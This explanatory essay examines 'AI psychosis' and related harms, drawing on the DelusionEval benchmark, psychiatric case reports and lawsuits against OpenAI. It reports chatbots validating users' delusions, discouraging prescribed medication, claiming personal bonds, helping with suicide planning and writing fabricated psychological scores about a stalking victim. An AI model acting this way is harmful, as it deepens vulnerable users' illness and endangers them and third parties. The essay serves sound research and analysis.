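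AI psychosis isn't a medical diagnosis. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality, mainly through hallucinations or delusions (false beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them). It can accompany mania, a state of unusually high mood and energy in which people barely sleep and sometimes believe they have special powers or a divine mission.

### How a conversation can feed a belief

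Each time a user sends a message, the model generates a reply from the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits. That includes its own earlier replies, so an agreeable remark from an hour ago becomes part of the input for the next answer.

In an invented example, a man keeps seeing the number 47 on receipts and number plates and asks a chatbot whether someone could be signalling to him. It replies that most people would have missed the pattern, suggests that the number marks turning points in his life, and asks where else he has seen it. He looks for more and reports six new sightings. The model's input now contains his idea, its own praise and theory, and six apparent confirmations. A reply that continues the investigation fits this text much better than one that calls the sightings coincidence.

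The man's confidence can grow even if he reasons sensibly. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the signals are real, and assumes the chatbot would agree with a true idea 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Each agreement then triples the odds, and after five he should be about 71% sure. But if the chatbot would agree 90% of the time either way, its agreement is not evidence and he should still be at 1%. Because each reply also depends on the ones before it, five agreements from one chatbot are much weaker evidence than the separate opinions of five friends.

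Psychosis involves more than misjudging how reliable a source is. On one psychiatric account, ordinary things start to feel intensely significant, and the delusion develops as an explanation for that feeling. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) suggests that a chatbot's grandiose replies may strengthen the feeling and so help the delusion take hold.

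The review article *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* finds a common pattern in press reports. People begin with practical tasks and move on to personal questions, and the chatbot's agreement then reinforces whatever troubling beliefs they bring. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose what they call a provisional mechanism, in which the user's vulnerability and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and tendency to make things up.

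### Simulated and real conversations

Most tests of this process use invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a delusion escalates. Automated judges score how far a model confirms the delusion, how far it helps the user act on it, and whether it suggests getting help. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a second language model plays 30 different people over 16 turns. They become distressed in some conversations that involve a delusion and in some that don't, which helps separate the effect of the delusion from that of the distress.

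Simulations are easy to repeat, but a language model imitating someone with psychosis may be much easier to persuade than a real person. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.

The researchers selected 589 passages, each up to about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours linked to delusions, such as endorsing a delusion or professing love. For each user message, they gave another model the real conversation up to that point and had GPT-5.1 judge its reply. They then discarded the reply and returned to the original transcript for the next message. The table gives some of the results for delusional behaviour.

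| Model | Replies showing delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The first row makes every other model look better than it should, because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot replied badly. GPT-4o's score fell to 50.3% when they reran it. The test also left out ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which may have made the original replies worse. Comparing GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

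Moore and colleagues tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that newer or larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a personal bond with the user, or showed similar behaviour, in 27.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can also score low for delusional behaviour and still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B rarely joined in a delusion, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

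To test whether long conversations make chatbots behave worse, the researchers added earlier messages from the same transcripts. Every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

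These results fit the idea of a feedback loop, with two complications. The effect of length persisted after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so the models weren't just copying their earlier replies. Length also had no clear effect on the behaviours they classed as sycophantic, such as attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. A model can apparently become more willing to join in a delusion without flattering the user more.

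Role-play may be part of the reason. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B writes out its reasoning, where it often justified its replies as fiction or metaphor. In one conversation about AI sentience, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. It didn't correct the user, even though the relevant fact was in its reasoning. The user may not have known that the model was treating the conversation as a story.

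The test drew on eighteen people, who can't represent everyone who talks to a chatbot while unwell. In earlier checks, the automated judging method had matched human annotators only 77.9% of the time. Each model also continued a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray, so the test didn't measure whether the model would have changed the subject on the first day.

### What psychiatrists have reported

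Clinical case reports cover very few people, but doctors have examined the patients and know their other circumstances. Shah and Morrin describe a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms at an event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He also talked at length to GPT-4o and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

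He gave his doctors a transcript of his exchanges with ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him "you might actually be at the frontier of human consciousness right now". When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", and so treated his question as evidence that he was well. ChatGPT did give some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited advice from a chatbot when he refused the drug.

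The doctors detained him and later, as part of his care plan, barred him from using ChatGPT. He recovered over several weeks, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started sleeping and received treatment, so it is hard to tell how much removing the chatbot helped. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to his illness speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause. There is better evidence that it affected his treatment, because he gave its advice as a reason at the time.

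Other cases differ in whether the delusion or the chatbot use came first. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports the opposite order in a 13-year-old girl, whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the three months before she reached hospital. Some of the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived with a fever, a cold and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness.

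### Michael Lines's complaint

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations and quotes his chats, though his lawyers chose the excerpts.

Lines started using ChatGPT in 2023 for tasks such as writing a poem about a pizzeria and getting advice on powerlifting. Doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024, and his lawyers say he had told GPT-4o about the diagnosis and his medication by that autumn. He increasingly asked it about scripture. On 10 February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which the crew diverted to Denver.

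On 1 March he told GPT-4o that he believed he was "the son of man" but couldn't really bring himself to believe it, and that he was worried he was "just in a crazy delusion". The chatbot allegedly described a "powerful spiritual awakening", possibly a divine calling, and told him that doubt was "part of the journey". When he mentioned that American Express had recorded his call, it correctly explained that banks do this routinely. Then it suggested that institutions might be reacting to something divine in him and told him to "watch for patterns", though anyone who looks for people behaving oddly will find some. The chatbot in the invented example did something very similar when it asked where else the man had seen the number 47.

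When Lines told ChatGPT about the flight on 17 March, it called the episode "a sign, a summons". By 21 March it was speaking as Jesus. On 23 March it allegedly wrote, "You're not crazy. You're consecrated."

Some of the other exchanges are weaker evidence. His lawyers include one from February in which Lines asked whether Mormon scripture calls Christ the son of man, and ChatGPT confirmed that it does. That's an ordinary answer to a factual question, and people with bipolar disorder should be able to get answers like that.

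The exchanges in which Lines expressed doubt are the most revealing. On 22 March he wrote, "This is GPT manipulation", and ChatGPT allegedly tried to convince him that it was real. If it had simply agreed with his latest message, it would have agreed that he might be deluded. Its replies fit the story that had built up better than his latest message, which is consistent with Moore and colleagues' finding that context matters. "Agreeing with the user" therefore seems too simple a description of what went wrong.

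Lines overdosed on 28 March and survived. OpenAI began rolling out the April update nearly four weeks later, so that update can't explain what happened to him.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the filing, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and guide people towards real-world support, and that the company works closely with mental health clinicians.

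### John Jacquez's complaint

John Jacquez, also 34 and from California, had sued OpenAI in January 2026. Futurism, a technology news site, interviewed him and reported on his complaint. He has schizoaffective disorder, which combines symptoms of psychosis with those of a mood disorder, and had been hospitalized three times before he used ChatGPT. He says he was stable from 2019 to 2024.

In September 2024 he went into hospital again, after ChatGPT had praised a "mathematical cosmology" that his family doubted. He kept using ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI let it draw on all of a user's past conversations, and within a day, according to the complaint, ChatGPT claimed to be a conscious being called Amari that his cosmology had brought to life. If so, memory may have extended the feedback loop from one conversation to the next, though the timing alone doesn't prove that.

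On 17 May, Jacquez told ChatGPT that he had seen an apparition of the Virgin Mary while sleep-deprived and in hospital. It allegedly replied, "That vision was not hallucination — it was revelation." OpenAI had finished rolling back the April update more than two weeks earlier, so the rollback evidently hadn't removed this kind of validation. OpenAI didn't immediately reply to Futurism's request for comment.

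Jacquez's history is somewhat better evidence of an effect than Lines's. He reports five stable years, then a breakdown after his relationship with ChatGPT became more intimate. He began to doubt his beliefs in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and responded to him differently. But by then he had also received weeks of treatment, and he was reading about people with similar experiences. His illness could also have returned for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

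The courts haven't resolved any of this. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including Jacquez's, and paused them until a judge was in place to handle them together. In August, a judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both steps are procedural and don't address whether ChatGPT made anyone ill.

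### What the chatbot could have known

Both blame and the choice between misuse and misalignment depend partly on whether the model had any information suggesting that the user was vulnerable. Suppose someone who has never mentioned her bipolar disorder asks for tips on staying up all night to finish a novel. The chatbot supplies some, and the lost sleep sets off a manic episode. Nothing in the conversation indicated that this advice was dangerous for her, so under DeepMind's definitions the decisive cause is extrinsic.

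Lines's case, if his allegations are accurate, is very different. He had disclosed his diagnosis and medication, claimed to be Jesus, and suggested that he might be deluded. Jacquez told ChatGPT that he had been sleep-deprived and in hospital when he had his vision, so the message it was answering contained the information it needed to respond more carefully.

ChatGPT may not have had access to Lines's diagnosis in March, even if he had mentioned it in the autumn, because a new conversation doesn't automatically include earlier ones. Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI's memory feature had saved his mental health history to his profile. OpenAI's records could show whether those details were part of the model's input when it told him he wasn't crazy. If they weren't, it would be wrong to say that the model ignored his diagnosis, though OpenAI's design would still have left it out.

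A model may not need a diagnosis, however. Shah and Morrin's patient had none to disclose, but he had asked about mushrooms, announced that he had "cracked the code", and wanted to know why he was in hospital. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports that Jacob Irwin, who is also suing OpenAI, had no previous diagnosis of mental illness either. A chatbot can't diagnose such people reliably, but it can decline to confirm to any user that they are a prophet. When Lines asked GPT-4o to speak as God again in October 2025, after OpenAI had updated its handling of distress, it offered support and declined to impersonate a divine being, neither of which required a diagnosis.

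### Did the chatbot cause the illness?

Illness can be a cause of heavy chatbot use as well as a result of it. People in a manic state sleep little, talk a lot and are full of ideas, and a chatbot is available at four in the morning when friends aren't. So thousands of messages before a hospital admission might be an early symptom.

Lines's own evidence partly supports this. His manic episode on the plane came before the chats in which he claimed to be the son of man. International Business Times' *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus* relays his comment that he isn't normally religious but becomes much more so when manic. His lawyers cite research that religious delusions occur in about 15% to 33% of manic episodes in people with bipolar disorder. This supports their argument that OpenAI should have recognised the signs, but it also means that he might have developed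 such a delusion without ChatGPT.

The available cases are also a selected group. People sue when something has gone badly wrong, and lawyers quote the worst replies. Moore and colleagues' participants had all reported harm. Someone who told a chatbot about a strange belief, was advised to see a doctor and did so is unlikely to appear in a lawsuit or in that study. Selection can also hide harm, since people who still believe their delusions have no reason to complain.

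The best-known population figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that's about 560,000 people a week. Lines's lawyers put it at 800,000, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Shah and Morrin caution that the estimate relies on automated analysis and that nobody has peer-reviewed it.

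When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate matters a lot. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those false flags would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The detector would also miss people who describe their delusions calmly.

Even a perfect count of users with signs of mania or psychosis wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Lines's lawyers put the share of American adults with bipolar disorder at about 3%. If the share among ChatGPT's users were only 1%, that would be 8 million people, and it wouldn't be surprising if several hundred thousand users showed such signs in a given week for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The same count would also be consistent with ChatGPT making many of them worse. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether the rate changed among the same users when it switched them from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

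There is little evidence so far that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Irwin's lack of an earlier diagnosis doesn't show that a chatbot caused the illness, because nobody with a psychotic illness is diagnosed before their first episode. It's more plausible that validation deepens or prolongs an episode that has already begun. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts gives this some support, since the sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right, though they weren't psychotic. The danger is probably greatest when a chatbot interferes with a patient's treatment, as one seems to have done when Shah and Morrin's patient refused his olanzapine.

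## What happens when the user means to harm themselves or someone else?

Like the man who wanted the payroll email, someone who tells a chatbot that he wants to die intends a harm and may ask for help with it. But he is also the person who would suffer the harm, and part of him may hope that somebody will talk him out of it. OpenAI and a bereaved family disagree in court over whether what such a user does counts as "misuse".

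### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn, according to the case summary in MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* section. Strict liability holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

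The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Adam's parents accuse OpenAI of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety. They allege that ChatGPT built a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could have supported him, discussed methods of suicide with him, and offered to help him write a note. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes the chatbot as "overwhelmingly friendly". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that by April it was helping him plan his death and "validating his plans". If this is true, ChatGPT both validated a dangerous intention and helped with it.

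OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

The parents give different figures, alleging that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Both sides' numbers could be right, because a message that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. None of these totals shows what ChatGPT wrote when Adam described a plan, and outsiders can't check because OpenAI submitted his chat logs under seal.

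### What OpenAI meant by misuse

OpenAI did attribute the death to misuse, but only as a fallback to its main position that ChatGPT didn't cause it. The sentence, which Futurism quotes at length, begins "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", and then attributes the harm, "in whole or in part", to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Headlines such as Thubron's, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reflect the wording fairly but leave out the condition that a cause can be attributed at all.

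To support this, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use. PC Gamer describes images of the filing in which OpenAI relies on the rule that users must follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to Thubron, OpenAI also cited a term against relying on the chatbot's output as the only source of factual information.

"Misuse" has a different meaning here from the one in Shah and colleagues' paper. In product liability, it means using a product in a way its maker didn't intend, even if the user doesn't want to hurt anyone. Standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb is misuse in this sense. Manufacturers generally still have to plan for misuse they can foresee, so OpenAI's lawyers had reason to include the word "unforeseeable". K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists foreseeable misuse, design defects and inadequate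 warnings as ways that early AI cases may frame a harm.

It would be hard to show that OpenAI couldn't foresee a distressed teenager talking to ChatGPT about suicide. A company that bans a use in its policies has already thought of it, and OpenAI has written that it tested its models' answers on suicide before launching the April 2025 update. It might have a better argument that it couldn't foresee a user deliberately bypassing its safety filters. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that OpenAI accused Adam Raine of doing this. But developers expect people to try that too, and they test for it.

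The parents reply that the product was defective as designed, and their complaint calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". If a chatbot's design leads it to encourage long, intimate conversations and to agree with users, then a user who has such conversations is using it normally. On this view, a rule in the terms of use doesn't help much, because the product's design encourages people to break it.

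The two positions are compatible. A court could find that the design was defective and that Adam's conduct also contributed, and the phrase "in whole or in part" allows for that.

So far, the courts have dealt only with where and how to hear the case, not with whether the misuse defence works. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the coordination of twelve suits, including the Raine case. OpenAI had supported coordination, but Adam's parents had opposed it. The lawyers who asked for it had listed "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the features that they say harmed users, along with ChatGPT's memory and its human-like manner. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October, the same day that eight state attorneys general brought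 their own cases, and that the lawyers expect the four suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

### Did ChatGPT miss the danger?

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If so, it was responding to the danger at least some of the time, and it is unlikely that it simply failed to detect that he was at risk. The figure supports OpenAI's argument that it didn't cause his death, but it also makes the death harder to call a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, where the system lacks a crucial fact.

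If ChatGPT noticed the danger and still validated his plans, eagerness to please could explain why. It's a weaker explanation for giving him information about methods, because a gap in refusal training or a false pretext that the model accepted would have the same result. With the full logs, researchers could find the points where ChatGPT stopped discouraging him and check whether he had just pleaded with it, reproached it or given it a pretext.

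The alleged flags suggest that monitoring failed as well. OpenAI's software apparently counted Adam's messages about suicide, but the parents allege that the company did nothing with the result. This is probably the best-supported of the three explanations, though it too rests on the parents' account. It doesn't depend on why the model wrote what it did.

### Is a suicidal user a bad actor?

Read literally, Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse covers suicide. It applies when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and it doesn't require the harm to fall on someone else.

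But the reasons for having a misuse category fit this case badly. Shah and colleagues wanted each area to group problems with similar remedies, and their remedies for misuse assume an adversary. Checking customers' backgrounds and suspending suspicious accounts make sense against a fraudster. Banning a suicidal teenager might remove one source of danger, but it would leave him as much at risk from everything else, and he may conclude that even the chatbot has turned him away. Refusing to describe methods is enough with a fraudster, but someone in crisis also needs a reply that takes him seriously and helps him reach another person.

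Suicidal intent is also less settled than a plan to steal. Many people who think about suicide are ambivalent, and OpenAI's own filing suggests that Adam may have been. According to the filing, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and been ignored. OpenAI raised this to show that his distress had other causes, but it also describes someone who wanted help, which isn't how an adversary behaves.

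It can also be unclear where the user's intention came from. The man with the payroll email had decided to rob his colleague before he opened the chatbot. OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, long before ChatGPT existed, while his parents say that the chatbot deepened them and cut him off from support. Both could be true. If a chatbot strengthens a user's wish to die and then helps him act on it, his intent is partly caused by the system, so it isn't the independent cause that separates misuse from other harms.

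When definitions of misuse refer to bad intent, they probably aren't meant to cover a user's intention to harm themselves, even though their wording includes it. But not every such case is misalignment. If a user completely hides that intention, for example by asking an ordinary-looking question about a medicine, the model may have had no way to know.

### How often chatbots face this

Conversations about suicide are common enough that even rare failures would affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that's about 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, about 12,000 people a week would be affected.

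The estimate has the same limits as the one for psychosis, and some of the people it includes may be safer because they talked to ChatGPT.

In the most relevant independent test, Moore and colleagues reran real conversations and found that GPT-5.4 discouraged violence or self-harm in fewer than two thirds of the relevant replies. The other replies didn't necessarily encourage harm, but a model with that record isn't reliable, even allowing for the difficulty of these passages. They also found that models failed more often in longer conversations. This matters for the Raine case because Adam used ChatGPT for months, and 100 referrals spread over that time are little evidence of how it responded near the end.

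After weeks of religious delusions, Michael Lines told GPT-4o that he wanted to end his life. His complaint alleges that it answered, "This is your moment to step out, to detach", according to The Straits Times. That reply is hard to defend if his lawyers quote it fairly. The model may have been going along with him, or it may have missed his meaning, since the reply reads like stock advice to someone leaving a bad job. The earlier messages would help show which explanation is right, especially if he had stated his wish plainly.

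The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died, filed one of the four new suits in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that he began asking ChatGPT about Stoicism in January, and that it led him on to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. On 30 March he asked directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. His parents allege that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards.

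OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so he was almost certainly talking to a newer model by then. Nothing in LBCI's report suggests that the chatbot flattered him. Stoic writers do discuss suicide, and an accurate summary of their views could be dangerous for a boy of his age without being sycophantic. Scheduling a post is an innocent request unless the model has access to the conversation from 30 March or the post itself makes its purpose clear, and a less agreeable chatbot might also have scheduled it. His parents mainly accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the means to flag the conversations, and on their account failed monitoring is the most natural explanation.

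### Doe v. OpenAI

A user who threatens someone else can harm a person who never agreed to talk to a chatbot. A San Francisco woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed a complaint against OpenAI on 9 April 2026. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), her lawyers say that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used GPT-4o heavily for months and came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. He then stalked her, sent damaging reports about her to her family and colleagues, and left threatening messages. Police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial.

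Doe didn't have his chats when she sued. Her lawyers relied on the documents he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, his emails to OpenAI, and changes in his behaviour. So many of the quotations from ChatGPT were relayed by a man who, by her account, was delusional. Her lawyers may have better evidence now. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April a judge told OpenAI to give them his chat logs within four days and to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May.

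Her complaint combines three things that need different explanations: what GPT-4o told him about himself, what it wrote for him about her, and what OpenAI's staff did with his account.

GPT-4o allegedly called the user's invention a "remarkable breakthrough", told him that he was "being watched and warned", and cited helicopters near his home as evidence. It also allegedly described his abusive messages to Doe as a "calculated" step that would protect them both. Doe's lawyers wrote that "ChatGPT told the user what he wanted to hear" in an application for an emergency order, quoted in Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*.

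The best evidence for this is an email he sent Doe in July 2025, after she urged him to see a mental health professional. He wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", even after he uploaded what he considered clinical proof. He said it now accepted his findings and scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". He credited the change to "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input".

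If that's accurate, GPT-4o disagreed with him at first and agreed after he had repeated himself for a very long time. A model that lacked medical knowledge would have had no reason to object at first, so sycophancy explains the later validation better than a failure to recognise that he was wrong. But the change could also have other causes. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, and he may have learned which ways of asking produced the answers he liked.

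**Help with drafting.** GPT-4o allegedly wrote dozens of reports about Doe in the style of a psychological assessment. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and gave her 26%. Another rated her on twelve dimensions, and some claimed to use a nonexistent citation style based on the American Psychological Association's. He sent such material to her family, friends and managers. When Doe complained to OpenAI in November 2025, months before she sued, she mentioned a score of 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26%, so at least this detail of her account was consistent.

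It's less clear that this was sycophantic compliance. A request for help stealing a bank password is obviously harmful, but people often ask chatbots whether a former partner treated them unfairly, and no developer would want a model to refuse to discuss that. Much of the danger came from his plan to send the reports to people who knew her. If he never mentioned that plan to ChatGPT, an important cause of the harm lay outside the conversation.

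However, even without any information about his plans, the conversation showed that the model had only his side of the story. The model had no basis for scoring the honesty of a woman it had never exchanged a message with, and it unnecessarily invented a clinical format that made the score look authoritative. OpenAI's own policies prohibited rating people on their social behaviour or personal traits. These faults are in the output itself, so they count as intrinsic even if his purpose was hidden.

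Researchers could test whether the scores favored the user by giving the same model the same events from Doe's perspective. If it gave her 96% and him 26%, it would be favoring whoever was the user. They could also submit his original request from a new account with no history. A refusal would suggest that the long relationship had made the model more likely to comply, while another confident report would point to a gap in its refusal training.

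Failure to recognise the danger is probably a simpler and better explanation than flattery for ChatGPT's response to a later request. On 31 December 2025, he allegedly had ChatGPT convert a sentence about Doe's disappearance into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and sent the result to her and her family. Her lawyers call the sentence a death threat, and she had good reason to read it as one. But it states that she has disappeared and that he has no evidence she is alive, which a model could mistake for a line from a story or a worried message. Converting text is also a mechanical task that prompts little judgement.

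On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day. The next day it restored the account and told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" it. He then complained that his paid subscription was still missing, and included a link to one of the reports about Doe. OpenAI staff replied with login instructions. He answered that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. Doe alleges that OpenAI then restored his full access.

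Doe reported him on 13 November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" the next day and, she alleges, never contacted her again. According to Bloomberg Law, the company says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its November reply, unless "the situation" means something narrower, such as his imminent release from custody.

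None of this depends on how eager GPT-4o was to please. Even a perfectly independent model wouldn't have answered Doe's email, and if staff had kept the account closed, the drafting on it would have ended without any change to the model. Nathan Mubasher, an outside lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal, found the decision to restore the account more striking than "the AI behavior" and called it a decision by a human being "with full information".

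The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about full information. Doe's lawyers write in the complaint's introduction that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when a staff member reviewed it, and several news reports repeat this. But later in the complaint they say the titles come from a screenshot the user sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The conversations may have existed in August, but the screenshot doesn't show that.

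The titles may also be less sinister than they sound. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the one about suffocation refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnea deprive their babies of oxygen. The man's list of papers supports this guess, as it includes "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". The software may even have flagged this theory, which involved hundreds of millions of suffocations a night, as talk of a mass-casualty weapon. If so, the reviewer may have been right that the flag was an error but still have missed that the man was unwell and fixated on a real person.

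That possibility doesn't excuse what happened in November. By then OpenAI had the victim's name, a description of the reports and a request to ban him. Failed monitoring best explains the company's part in the harm. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the rest, because much of it consists of OpenAI's own emails.

Doe's legal claims roughly follow these divisions. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, her design-defect claim is that the chatbot no longer rejected false premises, and her negligent-entrustment claim is that OpenAI chose to let a dangerous person keep using it. Partly on the basis of the reports, she also accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

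According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that it was reviewing the allegations, had blocked the relevant accounts and was improving how ChatGPT handles signs of distress.

### Planned violence

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* groups Doe's complaint with other cases about whether ChatGPT inflames real-world violence. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to others. Either safeguard can fail without the other, and in some cases the user may never make a request that the model could refuse.

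Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegations made on behalf of his estate. ChatGPT alledgedly told him that he wasn't crazy, that people he knew wanted to assassinate him, and that his mother had been spying on him and had tried to kill him. The report doesn't mention any request for help with an attack. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT validated a paranoid belief, and there was no harmful request for it to refuse. A tendency to go along with his story is enough to explain the replies. To protect Adams, ChatGPT would also have had to infer that a man who believes his mother is trying to kill him may attack her first.

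The estates of Soelberg and his mother are suing OpenAI separately. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let both cases continue. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused his suicide. OpenAI could argue in its defence that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but his mother can't have misused it, because she took no part in the conversation.

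After the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the widow of one of the two people killed sued OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports her allegation that ChatGPT told the accused gunman what would bring a shooting more national attention. Her lawyers argue that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. Their claim is about a failure to recognise danger, and nothing in the report suggests that he flattered or pressured the model. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Shah and colleagues' terms, OpenAI claims the cause was extrinsic, while the widow's lawyers say the conversation contained enough to reveal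 the threat. The full transcript should show which is closer to the truth.

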